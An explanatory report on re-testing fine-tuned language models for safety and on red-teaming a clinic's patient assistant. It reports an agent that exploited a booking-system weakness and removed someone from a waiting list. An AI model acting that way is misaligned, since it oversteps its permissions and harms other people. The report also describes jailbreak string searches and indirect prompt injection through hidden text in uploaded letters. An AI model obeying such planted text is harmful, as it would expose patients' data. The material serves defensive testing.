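With $\lambda = 0.2$, the part of each matrix's output that points along $v$ becomes 20 per cent larger. The patch needs no training, takes a minute or two to calculate for a small model, and can be applied to every derivative of the same original model. Like a LoRA add-on, it can be stored in a separate file.

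| Family | Safety | Resistance to cyber misuse | Answering harmless requests | General ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

The table gives the average change in points after patching, with higher scores always better. Safety improved in all four families, but every family became worse at answering harmless requests, and the largest models declined the most. The averages also don't show that three of the small Llama derivatives became worse overall, by 1.1 to 2.0 points. In a comparison on the same Llama models, a rival method called RESTA had the same overall gain, with a smaller improvement in safety and fewer needless refusals. Another,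 SafetyLock, lowered scores on harmless requests by 13.8 points.

The smaller gains are also uncertain. Three language models judged the replies, and all three agreed on only 22.4 per cent of them. With one judge at a time, the small models could appear to become safer or less safe, depending on the judge.

### A repair that acts mainly on harmful requests

Chhabra and colleagues tried to avoid needless refusals by limiting where their repair, SPECTRA, takes effect. They also take a refusal direction $r$ from the original model, but they strengthen it only within $\tilde{W}$, the part of a matrix's output that is most active on harmful requests:

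$$W' = W + \alpha\,r\,r^{\top}\tilde{W}$$

A harmless request should produce little activity in that part and so receive little extra push towards refusal. The method was tested on five published derivatives of Llama 2 and Gemma 2, with 7 and 9 billion parameters. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded before and after the repair. The attacks used either harmful requests from the model's own field or a program that searches for character strings that defeat refusals.

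| Model | Searched-for strings | Harmful requests in its field |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medical | 31% → 6% | 28.8% → 11.6% |
| Llama 2, legal | 66% → 43% | 17.0% → 6.5% |
| Llama 2, financial | 62% → 47% | 8.5% → 7.1% |
| Gemma 2, medical | 36% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% |
| Gemma 2, financial | 66% → 1% | 71.8% → 7.0% |

The method achieved the improvement on specialist requests without using any medical, legal or financial safety data. False refusals rose by at most 1.3 points, whereas an older method that pushes towards refusal on every request raised them by about 94 points. But the repaired legal and financial Llama models remained easy to attack. The repair made no difference to two of the other attacks on the financial Llama model, and the success rate of another attack on the financial Gemma model rose from 8 to 10 per cent.

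That Gemma model also lost 5 points on a reading test. Its score for following earlier instructions in long conversations fell from 29 to 13 per cent, although the medical Gemma model's score rose from 10 to 24 per cent. A clinic's assistant has to follow such instructions to stay within its role. Chhabra and colleagues also had to choose different settings for each model, so a firm would need test results to apply the repair properly.

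Retraining on safety examples is the simplest repair. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, 50 safety examples were enough to restore refusals in models fine-tuned on 5,000 harmless examples. The models mostly kept their general abilities, but one version of Llama lost almost 11 points on the same reading test.

None of these methods can replace a test of the checkpoint, the exact set of parameters that the firm intends to release. Scores can help the firm choose safer training data, and a repair is worth trying if a test finds weakened refusals, but the repaired model is a new checkpoint with its own errors. To calculate SQSD scores from scratch, the firm would have to train a harmful copy and a safe copy of the model and then process every patient message. Putting 500 harmful requests to the finished model is less work, and it measures how often the model complies, which the clinics need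 to know.

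## Re-testing a model after fine-tuning

To find out whether fine-tuning has made its model less safe, the medical-software firm has to test that model and the reference model with the same requests under the same conditions. It then has to decide whether the difference in their results is larger than chance would produce, and whether it is larger than the firm can accept.

The firm should set the acceptable difference before it sees any results, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose a limit that its model meets. *Best Practice* (2026), from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union that works on AI testing, treats such preregistration as good practice. With preregistration, testers agree on the experiments, and even draft the report, before they start work on the model. The guidance covers capability testing and leaves out refusal testing, but much of its advice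 applies to both.

In its plan, the firm might allow harmful compliance to rise by up to 2 percentage points. If the clinics receive 100 requests a year that the assistant should refuse, a 2-point rise means two more harmful replies a year. The limit for sexual content about a child should be zero.

### Keeping everything else the same

The firm first saves the exact parameters of both versions and changes neither model until the test is over. It also records the standing instructions, the software that runs the models and the format in which that software presents a conversation to them. NAAIMES warns that formatting errors can change a model's behaviour, and so can quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer digits to save memory. If the firm compares a compressed copy of its own model with a full-precision copy of the reference model, it may mistake the effect of compression for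 the effect of fine-tuning. Before the main test, it can check its set-up by trying to reproduce a score the developer published for the reference model.

The firm should also test both models at the same temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each piece of text. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable one. The firm should test at the temperature the clinics will use, and at others too if users can change it.

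A model may refuse a request once and carry it out the next time, even with identical settings. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of four temperatures. Another model classified each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of the requests received more than one classification across the 20 attempts.

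At temperature zero, the verdict still changed for 5 to 12 per cent of requests. Tiny rounding differences in the hardware were probably one cause, and the judge's inconsistency was another. One model gave five identical replies to each of 154 requests, yet the judge's verdicts on those replies differed for 9 of the requests.

For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, Larsen compared the verdict on a single reply with the majority verdict on five. The two agreed for 98.7 per cent of requests at temperature 0 but only 90.3 per cent at temperature 1. One reply per request is therefore reasonable at temperature 0, but about five are needed at higher temperatures. The firm should also count the requests for which at least one of the five replies was harmful, because a majority verdict would miss a model that explains how to forge a prescription one time in five.

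### Repeating the training

Chance also affects training. The training program shuffles the examples and makes other random choices based on a starting number called a seed, so changing the seed can produce a different model from the same data and settings. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council measured this effect in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025). They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 7 billion on two harmless instruction datasets of 14,624 examples each. They used five seeds for each combination of model and dataset and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. These runs and a further experiment produced 150 checkpoints, which they tested on the 440 requests in SORRY-Bench.

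Harmful compliance rose substantially for every combination of model and dataset, but the size of the rise depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, after four passes through the Dolly dataset, the Llama model complied with either 73 or 82 per cent of the requests depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests. Two firms that each trained the model once could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of their methods.

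Other seemingly minor details also affected the results. When Fraser and colleagues tested the same checkpoint five times at temperature 0.7, the scores varied, generally more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. Raising the temperature from zero to 0.7 increased the Llama models' average harmful compliance but had no clear effect on the Mistral models. The Llama models' ranges at the two temperatures overlapped so much that a team testing only one of these models might have concluded that temperature made no difference, or even that raising it made the model safer.

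They also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small hosted model, through OpenAI's service. On average it became safer, possibly because OpenAI had added safeguards, but the results again varied considerably between seeds. The fine-tuned versions sometimes wrote threats that the original had not.

The remedy is to train several versions with different seeds and report the result for each. This can be cheap with small models. Each GPT-4o-mini run cost between \$17 and \$38. A firm that can't afford to repeat the training can still test the checkpoint it intends to release, but it shouldn't present the result as a property of its data or method.

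### Replies that an automatic judge misreads

A second study from the National Research Council found problems in the scoring. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five datasets, using four LoRA settings for each. They then tested the fine-tuned models on 1,840 harmful requests from four benchmarks. Two of the datasets taught the models to answer with a single letter or with "true" or "false", and some models began answering harmful requests the same way.

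Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier made by Meta, judged many of these meaningless replies to be unsafe. When a user asked for help destroying the evidence of a murder, one model replied "FALSE", which the classifier counted as harmful. The classifier rated a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's replies as harmful on 27.0 per cent of requests before fine-tuning and 48.7 per cent after training on multiple-choice science questions. Much of that rise probably came from the classifier's mistakes.

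A firm can recognise this problem by reading the replies, which will be very short, irrelevant or repetitive. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also recommend always measuring perplexity, which indicates how improbable a text looks to another language model. If that model gives the $i$-th of $N$ pieces of text a probability $p_i$, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

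High perplexity suggests incoherent text. It may miss some failures, though, because a model that repeats a stock sentence produces predictable text. The clinical assistant that answered a question about stealing drugs by repeating a line about regulations might pass this check. For models that give only short answers, another remedy is to rewrite the harmful requests in the format of the task, for example as multiple-choice questions.

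Fluent replies can also mislead a judge, especially when they contain professional advice. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala et al., 2026) compared six automatic judges and found that they agreed fairly closely on requests about violence and other overt harms. On automated decisions and advice in regulated fields, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the replies unsafe, while the other judges mostly accepted them. The firm's replies consist largely of such advice.

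*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic judges with 6,642 human verdicts on replies to attacks and direct requests, and found that on average the judges did only slightly better than chance. The people had scored only replies that another judge had marked as harmful, so the cases were harder than those in a typical test. But the researchers also found that a judge's accuracy can change with the style of the model it is judging, which matters here because fine-tuning changes style. If a judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of the reference model's safe replies and 5 per cent of the fine-tuned model's, a test with 500 requests will show about 20 more false failures for the fine-tuned model.

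The firm should therefore use the same judge and rules for both models, remove the models' names and shuffle the replies together. People should then check a sample without seeing the judge's verdicts. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a person did this for 185 replies and agreed closely with the judge on unsafe compliance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Two clinicians could read every pair of replies where the judge's verdicts differ, along with a random sample of the rest. The scoring won't be perfectly blind if the fine-tuned model sounds like a receptionist, because its style will show which replies are its own.

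### Benchmarks that give opposite answers

The choice of benchmark can also reverse the conclusion. After training on mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a harmfulness rate well below the original's on SORRY-Bench, but above the original's on a set of requests that Vishnubhotla and colleagues had selected because they were clearly harmful.

The choice of measure can have the same effect. As the researchers continued to train the smallest Llama model on general instructions, Llama Guard judged a smaller share of its replies harmful, while the SORRY-Bench judge counted a larger share as compliance. The two measures can differ because a model can comply with a request to write an insult and still produce something harmless. For the clinics, the firm might count detailed help with stealing drugs as a failure and accept a reply that declines to help but describes treatment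 for addiction.

The firm should run several benchmarks and report each one separately. But running more tests also creates more chances of a false alarm. If each of five independent tests has a 5 per cent chance of signalling a change where none exists, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.95^5\approx 0.23$$

The firm can deal with this by naming its main benchmark in advance, or by requiring stronger evidence from each of the five.

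General benchmarks also need supplementing with red teaming by people who know the field. Seth and colleagues repaired their credit-risk assistant until it refused 93.5 per cent of general harmful requests, slightly more than before fine-tuning. Yet 91.7 per cent of its answers to prompts about unfair lending still used characteristics such as sex or religion to justify a decision. Pharmacists could test the medical model by trying to obtain controlled drugs, and receptionists could test it by posing as relatives asking for confidential information.

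To compare the two models fairly, the red team should spend the same amount of time on each. Testers who develop attacks only on the fine-tuned model and then try them on the reference model will tend to exaggerate the difference, because they will have kept only the attacks that worked on the fine-tuned model. Repeating a successful attack on the reference model is still a good way to check whether a particular failure is new.

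### A worked example

Suppose the firm puts 500 harmful requests to each model at temperature zero. The reference model complies with 20 and the fine-tuned model with 45, so the harmful compliance rate rises from 4 to 9 per cent. These invented figures give the following pairs:

| | Fine-tuned model refuses | Fine-tuned model complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model refuses | 445 | 35 | 480 |
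| Reference model complies | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 455 | 45 | 500 |

The two models behave alike on 455 requests, and these pairs cannot show which model is safer. Of the other 45, 35 became unsafe and 10 became safe. If fine-tuning had no overall effect, a changed verdict would be equally likely to go either way, and the firm would expect about 22 or 23 in each direction. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split departs from this. With $b$ for the replies that became unsafe and $c$ for those that became safe,

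$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(35-10)^2}{45}\approx 13.9$$

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time. A more cautious version, used in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it and gives 12.8 here. An exact version for small numbers, which *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains with a similar example, treats the 45 changes as tosses of a fair coin. A fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven in about one of every 4,000 sets of 45 tosses.

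The firm therefore has strong evidence that this checkpoint complies with requests of this kind more often than the reference model does, if the scoring is sound. The requests also have to differ in substance, because ten rewordings of one request aren't ten independent pieces of evidence.

The test does not show whether the change is acceptable. For that, the firm needs a range for the size of the increase:

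$$\frac{b-c}{n}\pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}=5.0\pm 2.6\text{ percentage points}$$

The whole range, from 2.4 to 7.6 points, is above the firm's limit of 2 points, so this checkpoint fails.

A model would not pass merely because the measured rise in compliance could easily be chance. With only 100 requests and the same pattern, 7 replies might become unsafe and 2 safe. The compliance rate would again rise by 5 points, but the test value would be only 2.8. To show that a model meets the limit, the firm needs a range for the rise that lies entirely below 2 points. If 9 per cent of verdicts changed but the changes cancelled out exactly, the range with 500 requests would still reach 2.6 points. The firm would need about 900 requests to bring it below 2.

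McNemar's test also doesn't measure how results vary between training runs. All 500 comparisons involve the same fine-tuned checkpoint, so adding requests makes the estimate for that checkpoint more precise but leaves the firm with a sample of one run. Suppose the firm trains four more versions with different seeds, and they comply with 28, 52, 24 and 39 requests. Across the five runs, the increase over the reference model ranges from 0.8 to 6.4 points and averages 3.5. Two of the five runs are within 2 points of the reference model, so a firm that trained only once could have reached either conclusion about its method.

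The firm may want to release the version that complied with only 24 requests. It should first test that version on new requests, because the best of five results is likely to be partly due to luck.

### Refusing legitimate questions

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on all of these tests and, as Fraser and colleagues point out, would be useless. The firm therefore needs a second set of questions that sound alarming but deserve an answer. For example, a patient may ask whether a drug can end a pregnancy because she wants to avoid that outcome. Some general benchmarks include such questions. Seth and colleagues report refusals on one such set separately from their main safety score, so that needless refusals don't make a model look safer.

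Suppose the firm adds 300 legitimate medical questions to its test and also tries a repaired version of its model. The figures are again invented:

| Version | Harmful requests carried out, of 500 | Legitimate questions refused, of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20 (4%) | 30 (10%) |
| Fine-tuned model | 45 (9%) | 12 (4%) |
| Repaired model | 15 (3%) | 66 (22%) |

Fine-tuning has made the model more willing to answer both harmful and legitimate questions. The repair brings harmful compliance below its original level, but the model now refuses more than a fifth of patients' legitimate questions. If the firm had tested only the harmful requests, it would have chosen the repaired version. It should also set a limit for needless refusals in advance, and apply McNemar's test to both sets of questions. Clinicians also have to check the answers, since an answer that gives the wrong dose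 is no better than a refusal.

### When to test again

New training data should trigger a new test even if the task stays the same. In Choudhari and Singh's booking-service experiment, fine-tuning weakened refusals more when personal data was left in the messages. Fraser and colleagues kept the questions in their datasets but replaced the human answers with answers from the original Llama model, and fine-tuning then did much less damage. If the firm adds messages from another group of clinics, its previous test result no longer applies. The same is true if it trains again on the old data, because each run produces a new checkpoint.

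When the developer releases a new reference model, the firm has to repeat the whole comparison, since both the reference model's behaviour and the effect of fine-tuning may have changed. It should also compare its new version with the one the clinics already use. A new reference model might comply with 10 per cent of harmful requests and the version fine-tuned from it with 11 per cent. Fine-tuning would have added only 1 percentage point, but the new version would still be less safe for clinics whose current assistant complies with 5 per cent.

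Changing the temperature or other decoding settings, which determine how the model chooses words, can change its replies without changing its parameters. In Larsen's experiment, the share of requests on which the Llama model's verdict varied rose from 5.1 per cent at temperature zero to 23.6 per cent at temperature 1. After changing these settings, the firm can skip the training runs and put the requests to both existing models again. It should do the same if it compresses its model to run on a smaller computer.

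A repaired model needs a full test because the repair can make it less safe or less capable. Seth and colleagues tried to restore their clinical assistant's refusals by adding a safety-related change to its parameters. At full strength, the change reduced the refusal rate to 13.5 per cent and the score on medical exam questions to 20.7 per cent. At a much lower strength, it raised refusals on HarmBench from 57.5 to 72.0 per cent and left the medical score almost unchanged.

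Vishnubhotla and colleagues found similar results with SafeLoRA, which adjusts a LoRA add-on to preserve safety. It often helped, but for a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, trained on science questions, even the safest version they found was slightly more harmful than the ordinary one and about 10 points less accurate. If the firm uses its test requests to choose the strength of a repair, it needs a fresh set for the final test. New tools, databases or filters don't change the model, but the firm needs to test the finished application after adding them.

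## Testing the finished application

The clinics now connect the fine-tuned model to patient records and the appointment book, write its standing instructions, add filters and put a chat window in front of it. This is the application stage, when testers can first examine what patients will use. A growing number of researchers and officials think most testing should happen at this stage.

The case for testing the finished application is strong because the clinics know things that nobody earlier in the chain could know. They know that their users include frightened parents and people who write in Polish, that the assistant can cancel appointments as well as describe them, and whose records it can open. They also know how much harm a mistake could do. "You can wait until Monday" is a harmless answer to a question about a repeat prescription, but it could kill a patient with chest pain. Testing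 the assembled product follows directly from Narayanan and Kapoor's view that safety is mostly not a property of the model.

### Singapore's pilot

In 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations with 16 specialist testing firms to test the AI applications they deploy. Sixteen of the applications were already live, some only for selected users. Twelve served the deployer's own staff, and in twelve a person remained involved in the workflow. An assistant that answers patients directly is therefore riskier than most of the applications in the pilot.

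Each deployer first decided which risks mattered. Some started from a long published list of AI risks and rated each one for their own product. Others, including Changi Airport, started from what would matter to the people affected, which the foundation found faster but harder to justify to a regulator. Inaccurate answers were the most common concern, chosen for 15 applications. Breaches of industry rules or company policy and unsafe content were each chosen for nine, and inappropriate disclosure of data for only three. The choices closely reflected what each product did. A recruitment company worried about bias, and a fact-checking service worried that attackers would get it to label scam messages as genuine.

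Testers used ready-made benchmarks for only five applications, mainly to check for general problems such as offensive content, because no public benchmark covers a company's internal documents. Seven applications went through adversarial red teaming. Most testers relied on questions written for the particular application, or on simulated users with unusual requests.

At Changi General Hospital, the application summarised medical reports and recommended how closely doctors should monitor each patient. The obvious test was to compare its final output with what a medical expert would have written. The testing firm, Softserve, added two tests inside the application. One compared the facts the model had extracted from the reports with a correct list. The other ran those facts through the medical guideline's decision tree, a fixed set of rules, and compared the result with the application's recommendation.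 If a recommendation was wrong, the hospital could tell whether the model had misread the report or misapplied the guideline. Both extra tests used ordinary scripts, so they did not depend on another language model's judgment. The foundation warns that a general score for summary quality can hide a fatal omission, such as leaving out the number of polyps in a colonoscopy report.

Changi Airport's chatbot for travellers, AskMax, needed different tests because anyone can write to it. One firm, PRISM Eval, used an automated tool to make thousands of attempts, over several turns of conversation, to draw out unsafe replies in six areas. Another, Guardrails AI, worked with airport staff to invent types of traveller, then generated large numbers of realistic questions that each type might ask. It looked for made-up answers, toxic content and false refusals, where AskMax refused a request it should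 have been able to answer from its own documents. A false refusal could occur, for example, if a traveller asked about packing a penknife and the chatbot refused to discuss knives.

Many of the projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, though a few took hundreds of hours. Teams spent much of that time deciding what to test. Thirteen of the 17 teams had trouble finding or producing suitable test data, and four could not see enough of what happened inside the application. The foundation's main lessons were to choose which risks to test based on the product, budget for creating test data, test components as well as outputs, and have human experts check any language model used as a judge.

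The pilot shows that deployers can organise such tests, but not how many failures the tests catch. IMDA and the foundation chose not to ask for the results. Participation was also voluntary, and the testing firms sell the services that the pilot promoted.

Most teams used only a few hundred test cases, which limits what they could have found. If a failure occurs in a share $p$ of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent tests is

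$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With 300 tests, a failure that affects 1 conversation in 100 has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once, but one that affects 1 in 1,000 has only a 26 per cent chance. In clinics that receive 100,000 messages a year, the rarer failure would still occur about 100 times a year. The pilot's report includes an estimate from Guardrails AI that about 10,000 prompts are enough to catch a 1-in-10,000 failure with 99.99 per cent confidence. By the same calculation as above, 10,000 prompts would give only 63 per cent confidence, and reaching 99.99 per cent would take about 92,000.

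### The Starter Kit since the pilot

IMDA drew on the pilot to write voluntary testing guidelines, which it first published as a draft covering four risks. Version 1.0, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (IMDA, January 2026), covers five: inaccuracy, bias in decisions, undesirable content, data leakage and vulnerability to hostile prompts. For each risk, IMDA recommends testing the application's output first and then its components, either alone or by switching one off to see what changes. Component tests can reveal faults even when the output looks right, such as when an application retrieves the wrong documents but still gives a correct answer.

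IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a broad one. It sets no universal pass mark, because a diagnostic tool must be more accurate than a shop's enquiry desk. That is sensible, but it leaves the deployer with the hardest decision, which is where to set the pass mark. IMDA repeats the mistaken 10,000-prompt estimate in a footnote.

The kit has since become part of a larger programme. According to the OECD, the pilot became a permanent "sandbox" in July 2025. Deployers and testing firms work together in the sandbox for up to three months, then publish a case study or report. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes ISO/IEC 42119-8, a proposed international standard on benchmarking and red teaming that builds on the kit.

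On 14 October 2026, IMDA extended the kit to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports that the new tests examine which tools an agent used, what information it opened and whether it respected its permissions. One incident that IMDA's chief executive cited at the launch resembles the clinics' situation. An agent asked to book a gym class in Australia found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A tester who read only the agent's final message might have seen a successful booking.

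### Scale AI's three priorities

Wang, Knight and colleagues at Scale AI, the company that later tested Inkling for misuse, argue in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025) that much academic red teaming works on the wrong problems. They propose three priorities.

The first is to test the product against a clear statement of what it may and may not do, before testing for abstract social biases or ethical principles. For the clinics, "protect privacy" is too vague to test, but the red team can try to make the product break the rule "never reveal anything from a record to someone other than the patient or an authorised carer". This approach still covers bias, because the hiring bias that Karvonen and Marks found would violate any sensible specification for recruitment software.

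Second, red teams should imitate realistic attackers. Someone attacking a hosted product has a limited number of attempts before the company notices, but can spread an attack over a long conversation. Someone who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune the refusals away, so testing an open-weight model with clever prompts shows little about what that attacker could do. Agents have more points of attack, because hostile text can reach them through web pages, documents and tools. They can also do harm by combining permitted actions, as when an agent saves a private photograph and then emails it to the wrong person.

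The third priority is the system, which Wang and colleagues define as the product together with its users, staff, monitoring and surroundings. Many harms build up over several exchanges, so a company can examine whole conversations, ban abusive users and repair a weakness soon after discovering it. These measures work best for slow harms, because banning a user to whom the assistant has already disclosed a patient's HIV result does not make the result private again. Since the company relies on monitoring to catch slow harms, the red team should also try to get past it.

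The roadmap relies on argument rather than experiment, but its practical advice is good. Testers should examine each safeguard separately as well as in combination, because two filters that miss the same attacks protect little better than one. They should also be wary of an attack success rate reported on its own. A team that tries one attack and succeeds can report a rate of 100 per cent. If it also tries 99 attacks that fail, the rate drops to 1 per cent, but the product is just as weak.

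### How much the surrounding software changes a model's answers

If the software around a model, called a scaffold, often changed the model's safety, that would be a strong reason to test the finished application. Gringras (2026) measured this effect in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, using six models and 60,112 scored answers. Each model answered questions once directly and once through each of three scaffolds. The questions came from four benchmarks, on social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy, and the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

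In the first scaffold, called ReAct, the model reasons in steps and can call simple tools such as a calculator. The second adds a critic, a copy of the same model that reviews the draft answer for safety and accuracy before the first copy revises it. In the third, map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, answers each part in a separate call, and combines the answers in a final call. The table gives the share of safe answers when the models answered directly, and the change in percentage points with each scaffold.

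| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| All answers | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

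On average, two of the three scaffolds made almost no difference. Much of the loss with map-reduce came from the test format. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and when the model split a question up, the calls that worked on the parts usually did not receive the answer options. Gringras put the options back for 200 questions. DeepSeek gave 162 safe answers directly, 101 with map-reduce, and 141 with map-reduce and the options restored, recovering 40 of the 61 lost answers (66 per cent). The recovery was 91 per cent for Claude Opus, 63 per cent for Mistral, 40 per cent for GPT-5.2 and zero for Llama 4.

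A separate experiment with five models measured the effect of the answer format without splitting the questions. Asking the same question in open-ended instead of multiple-choice form raised the safety score by 4.8 points for bias, 5.7 for misconceptions and 19.6 for sycophancy. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so part of the gap may come from the difference in scoring. Even so, the answer format could change a score by more than any scaffold did on average.

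A scaffold that splits up a patient's message has no multiple-choice options to lose, but it could lose other information, such as a mention at the start that she is pregnant. The averages also hide large effects. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The critic improved answers about misconceptions, but it reduced accuracy from 84.9 to 67.9 per cent on bias questions where the passage clearly stated the answer. If a clinic adds a cautious reviewer to its assistant, the assistant could stop telling patients things that are plainly in their records.

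These results weaken the claim that a model's own test scores are useless once someone builds a product around it. They also support testing each configuration, because nobody could have predicted from the averages which model would get worse. But the scaffolds were much simpler than a real product. They had no outside data, and the models called a tool in only about a quarter of the ReAct runs with usable records. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how safe an assistant would be if it could open patient records and cancel appointments.

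### A red-team plan for the clinics

To test those abilities safely, the clinics need a copy of the whole application that has the same permissions but uses invented patients and an invented appointment book. The copy should log every record the assistant opens and every change it makes. The red team needs a nurse or doctor, a receptionist, someone who understands software security and speakers of the patients' main languages. The team should agree on what counts as a failure before it starts testing.

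Testers can begin with the patient records. One logs in as a patient and asks for her husband's test results, first openly and then with a plausible story: he is in hospital, he gave her permission, and the surgeon needs the result today. Others play an estranged partner or the mother of a 17-year-old. Each invented record contains a unique phrase, so a script can search every reply for another patient's data. Testers should also check the log, because the assistant should not open the husband's record even if it then refuses to discuss it. The security specialist should also bypass the model and use the assistant's own login to request the husband's record. If the database returns it, only the model's refusals protect the record, and the clinics should limit the login to the current patient's record.

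The team should repeat these attempts in other languages. IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026) describes data leakage from applications as still "a work in progress". In some languages, the AI did not treat "special words" as meaning the same as "protected information", so a simple question could bypass its safeguards.

To test urgency advice, clinicians write perhaps 200 cases that need same-day or emergency care and a similar number that don't. The difficult cases are those that don't sound urgent. A man asks about indigestion tablets and mentions in passing that his arm aches. A woman says she bumped her head yesterday and feels fine, but her record shows that she takes a blood thinner. If the assistant tells her to rest at home, the team checks the log to see whether it read her list of medicines. If it didn't, the fault is in retrieval; otherwise it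 is in the model or its instructions. The team should count missed emergencies separately from false alarms, because one missed heart attack would barely change an average that includes many correct answers about colds. Even if the assistant gets all 200 urgent cases right, the true rate of misses could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent, so a nurse should continue to see messages that mention certain symptoms.

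The gym incident is a good model for the booking tests. The team fills the appointment book and has a patient insist on being seen today, then checks whether the assistant has moved or cancelled another patient's appointment. It also tests ambiguous messages such as "I can't do Tuesday", which might mean that the patient wants another day. An assistant that cancels instead could remove an urgent cancer referral. The team also slows the booking system's responses to see whether the assistant tries again and books twice. A script can compare the appointment book before and after each conversation, and only the current patient's entries should differ. As with records, the safest fix is usually in the tool, which should reject changes to other people's appointments and ask for confirmation before any cancellation.

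Finally, the team tests indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that the model is supposed to read as information. A patient could upload a letter with an instruction in tiny white type to mark him as an emergency. More dangerously, he could send a message with a hidden instruction to list everyone who has an appointment that day, which the assistant would read when a receptionist asks it to summarise his messages. At that point the assistant may be working with the receptionist's permissions instead of the patient's. Testers should try both attacks, with the filters on and off, and judge by what the assistant does. It fails if the log shows that it opened the day's list, even if its reply ignores the instruction. Written instructions to ignore such text are a weak defence on their own, as OpenAI's test with the phrase "access granted" suggested.

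A first round might take the 50 to 100 hours that many of the pilot's teams needed, but only if the clinics already have a test copy. Building a test copy with realistic records and a working appointment book could easily take longer than the attacks.

### What the clinics cannot test or repair

Many deployers could not carry out this plan. A clinic that buys the assistant as a service may be unable to see which records the assistant opened. Four of the pilot's teams had a similar problem because they lacked detailed traces. Small clinics may not have a security specialist, and no clinic can measure the dangerous knowledge that the model's refusals hide.

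Duplicated work is a problem here too. If 1,000 clinics each spent 75 hours on testing, they would use 75,000 hours in total, much of it trying the same attacks on the same product.

Even a test that finds a flaw may come too late. Suppose the clinics discover a week before launch that the assistant underestimates emergencies described in Yoruba. The weakness is in the model's parameters, which the clinics may have no right or ability to change. They can send Yoruba messages to a nurse, delay the launch or buy another product, but only the medical-software firm or the developer can correct the model, and by then both may have thousands of other customers using it.

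Application tests also don't cover the risk from a model used outside the application. If someone steals the firm's model, or downloads the open-weight original and uses it to plan a poisoning, the clinics' filters, permissions and nurses are not there to stop the misuse. Only the developer's tests before release are relevant to this risk.

Supporters of application testing reply that shared tools and outside testers can lower the cost. The AI Verify Foundation offers a free toolkit called Moonshot, and its *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* shows how a deployer can connect its application, choose a ready-made test, such as one for data disclosure, and receive a grade from A to E. The foundation has also begun to accredit testing firms, partly to help deployers find competent ones, according to its *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The first five firms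 received accreditation in October. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that accreditation lasts one year and covers only the kinds of testing in which each firm has proved its competence.

The reply is right about general tests, since a thousand clinics have no reason to write them separately. It is weaker for tests specific to the application, which matter most at this stage. Most of the pilot's teams struggled to get test data for their own application, and IMDA recommends no standard benchmark for data leakage or biased decisions because both depend so heavily on the product. A ready-made test of data disclosure doesn't include a clinic's rules about which receptionist may see which record. Outside testers can supply skills that a clinic lacks, but someone still has to pay them, and five firms can't serve thousands of deployers.

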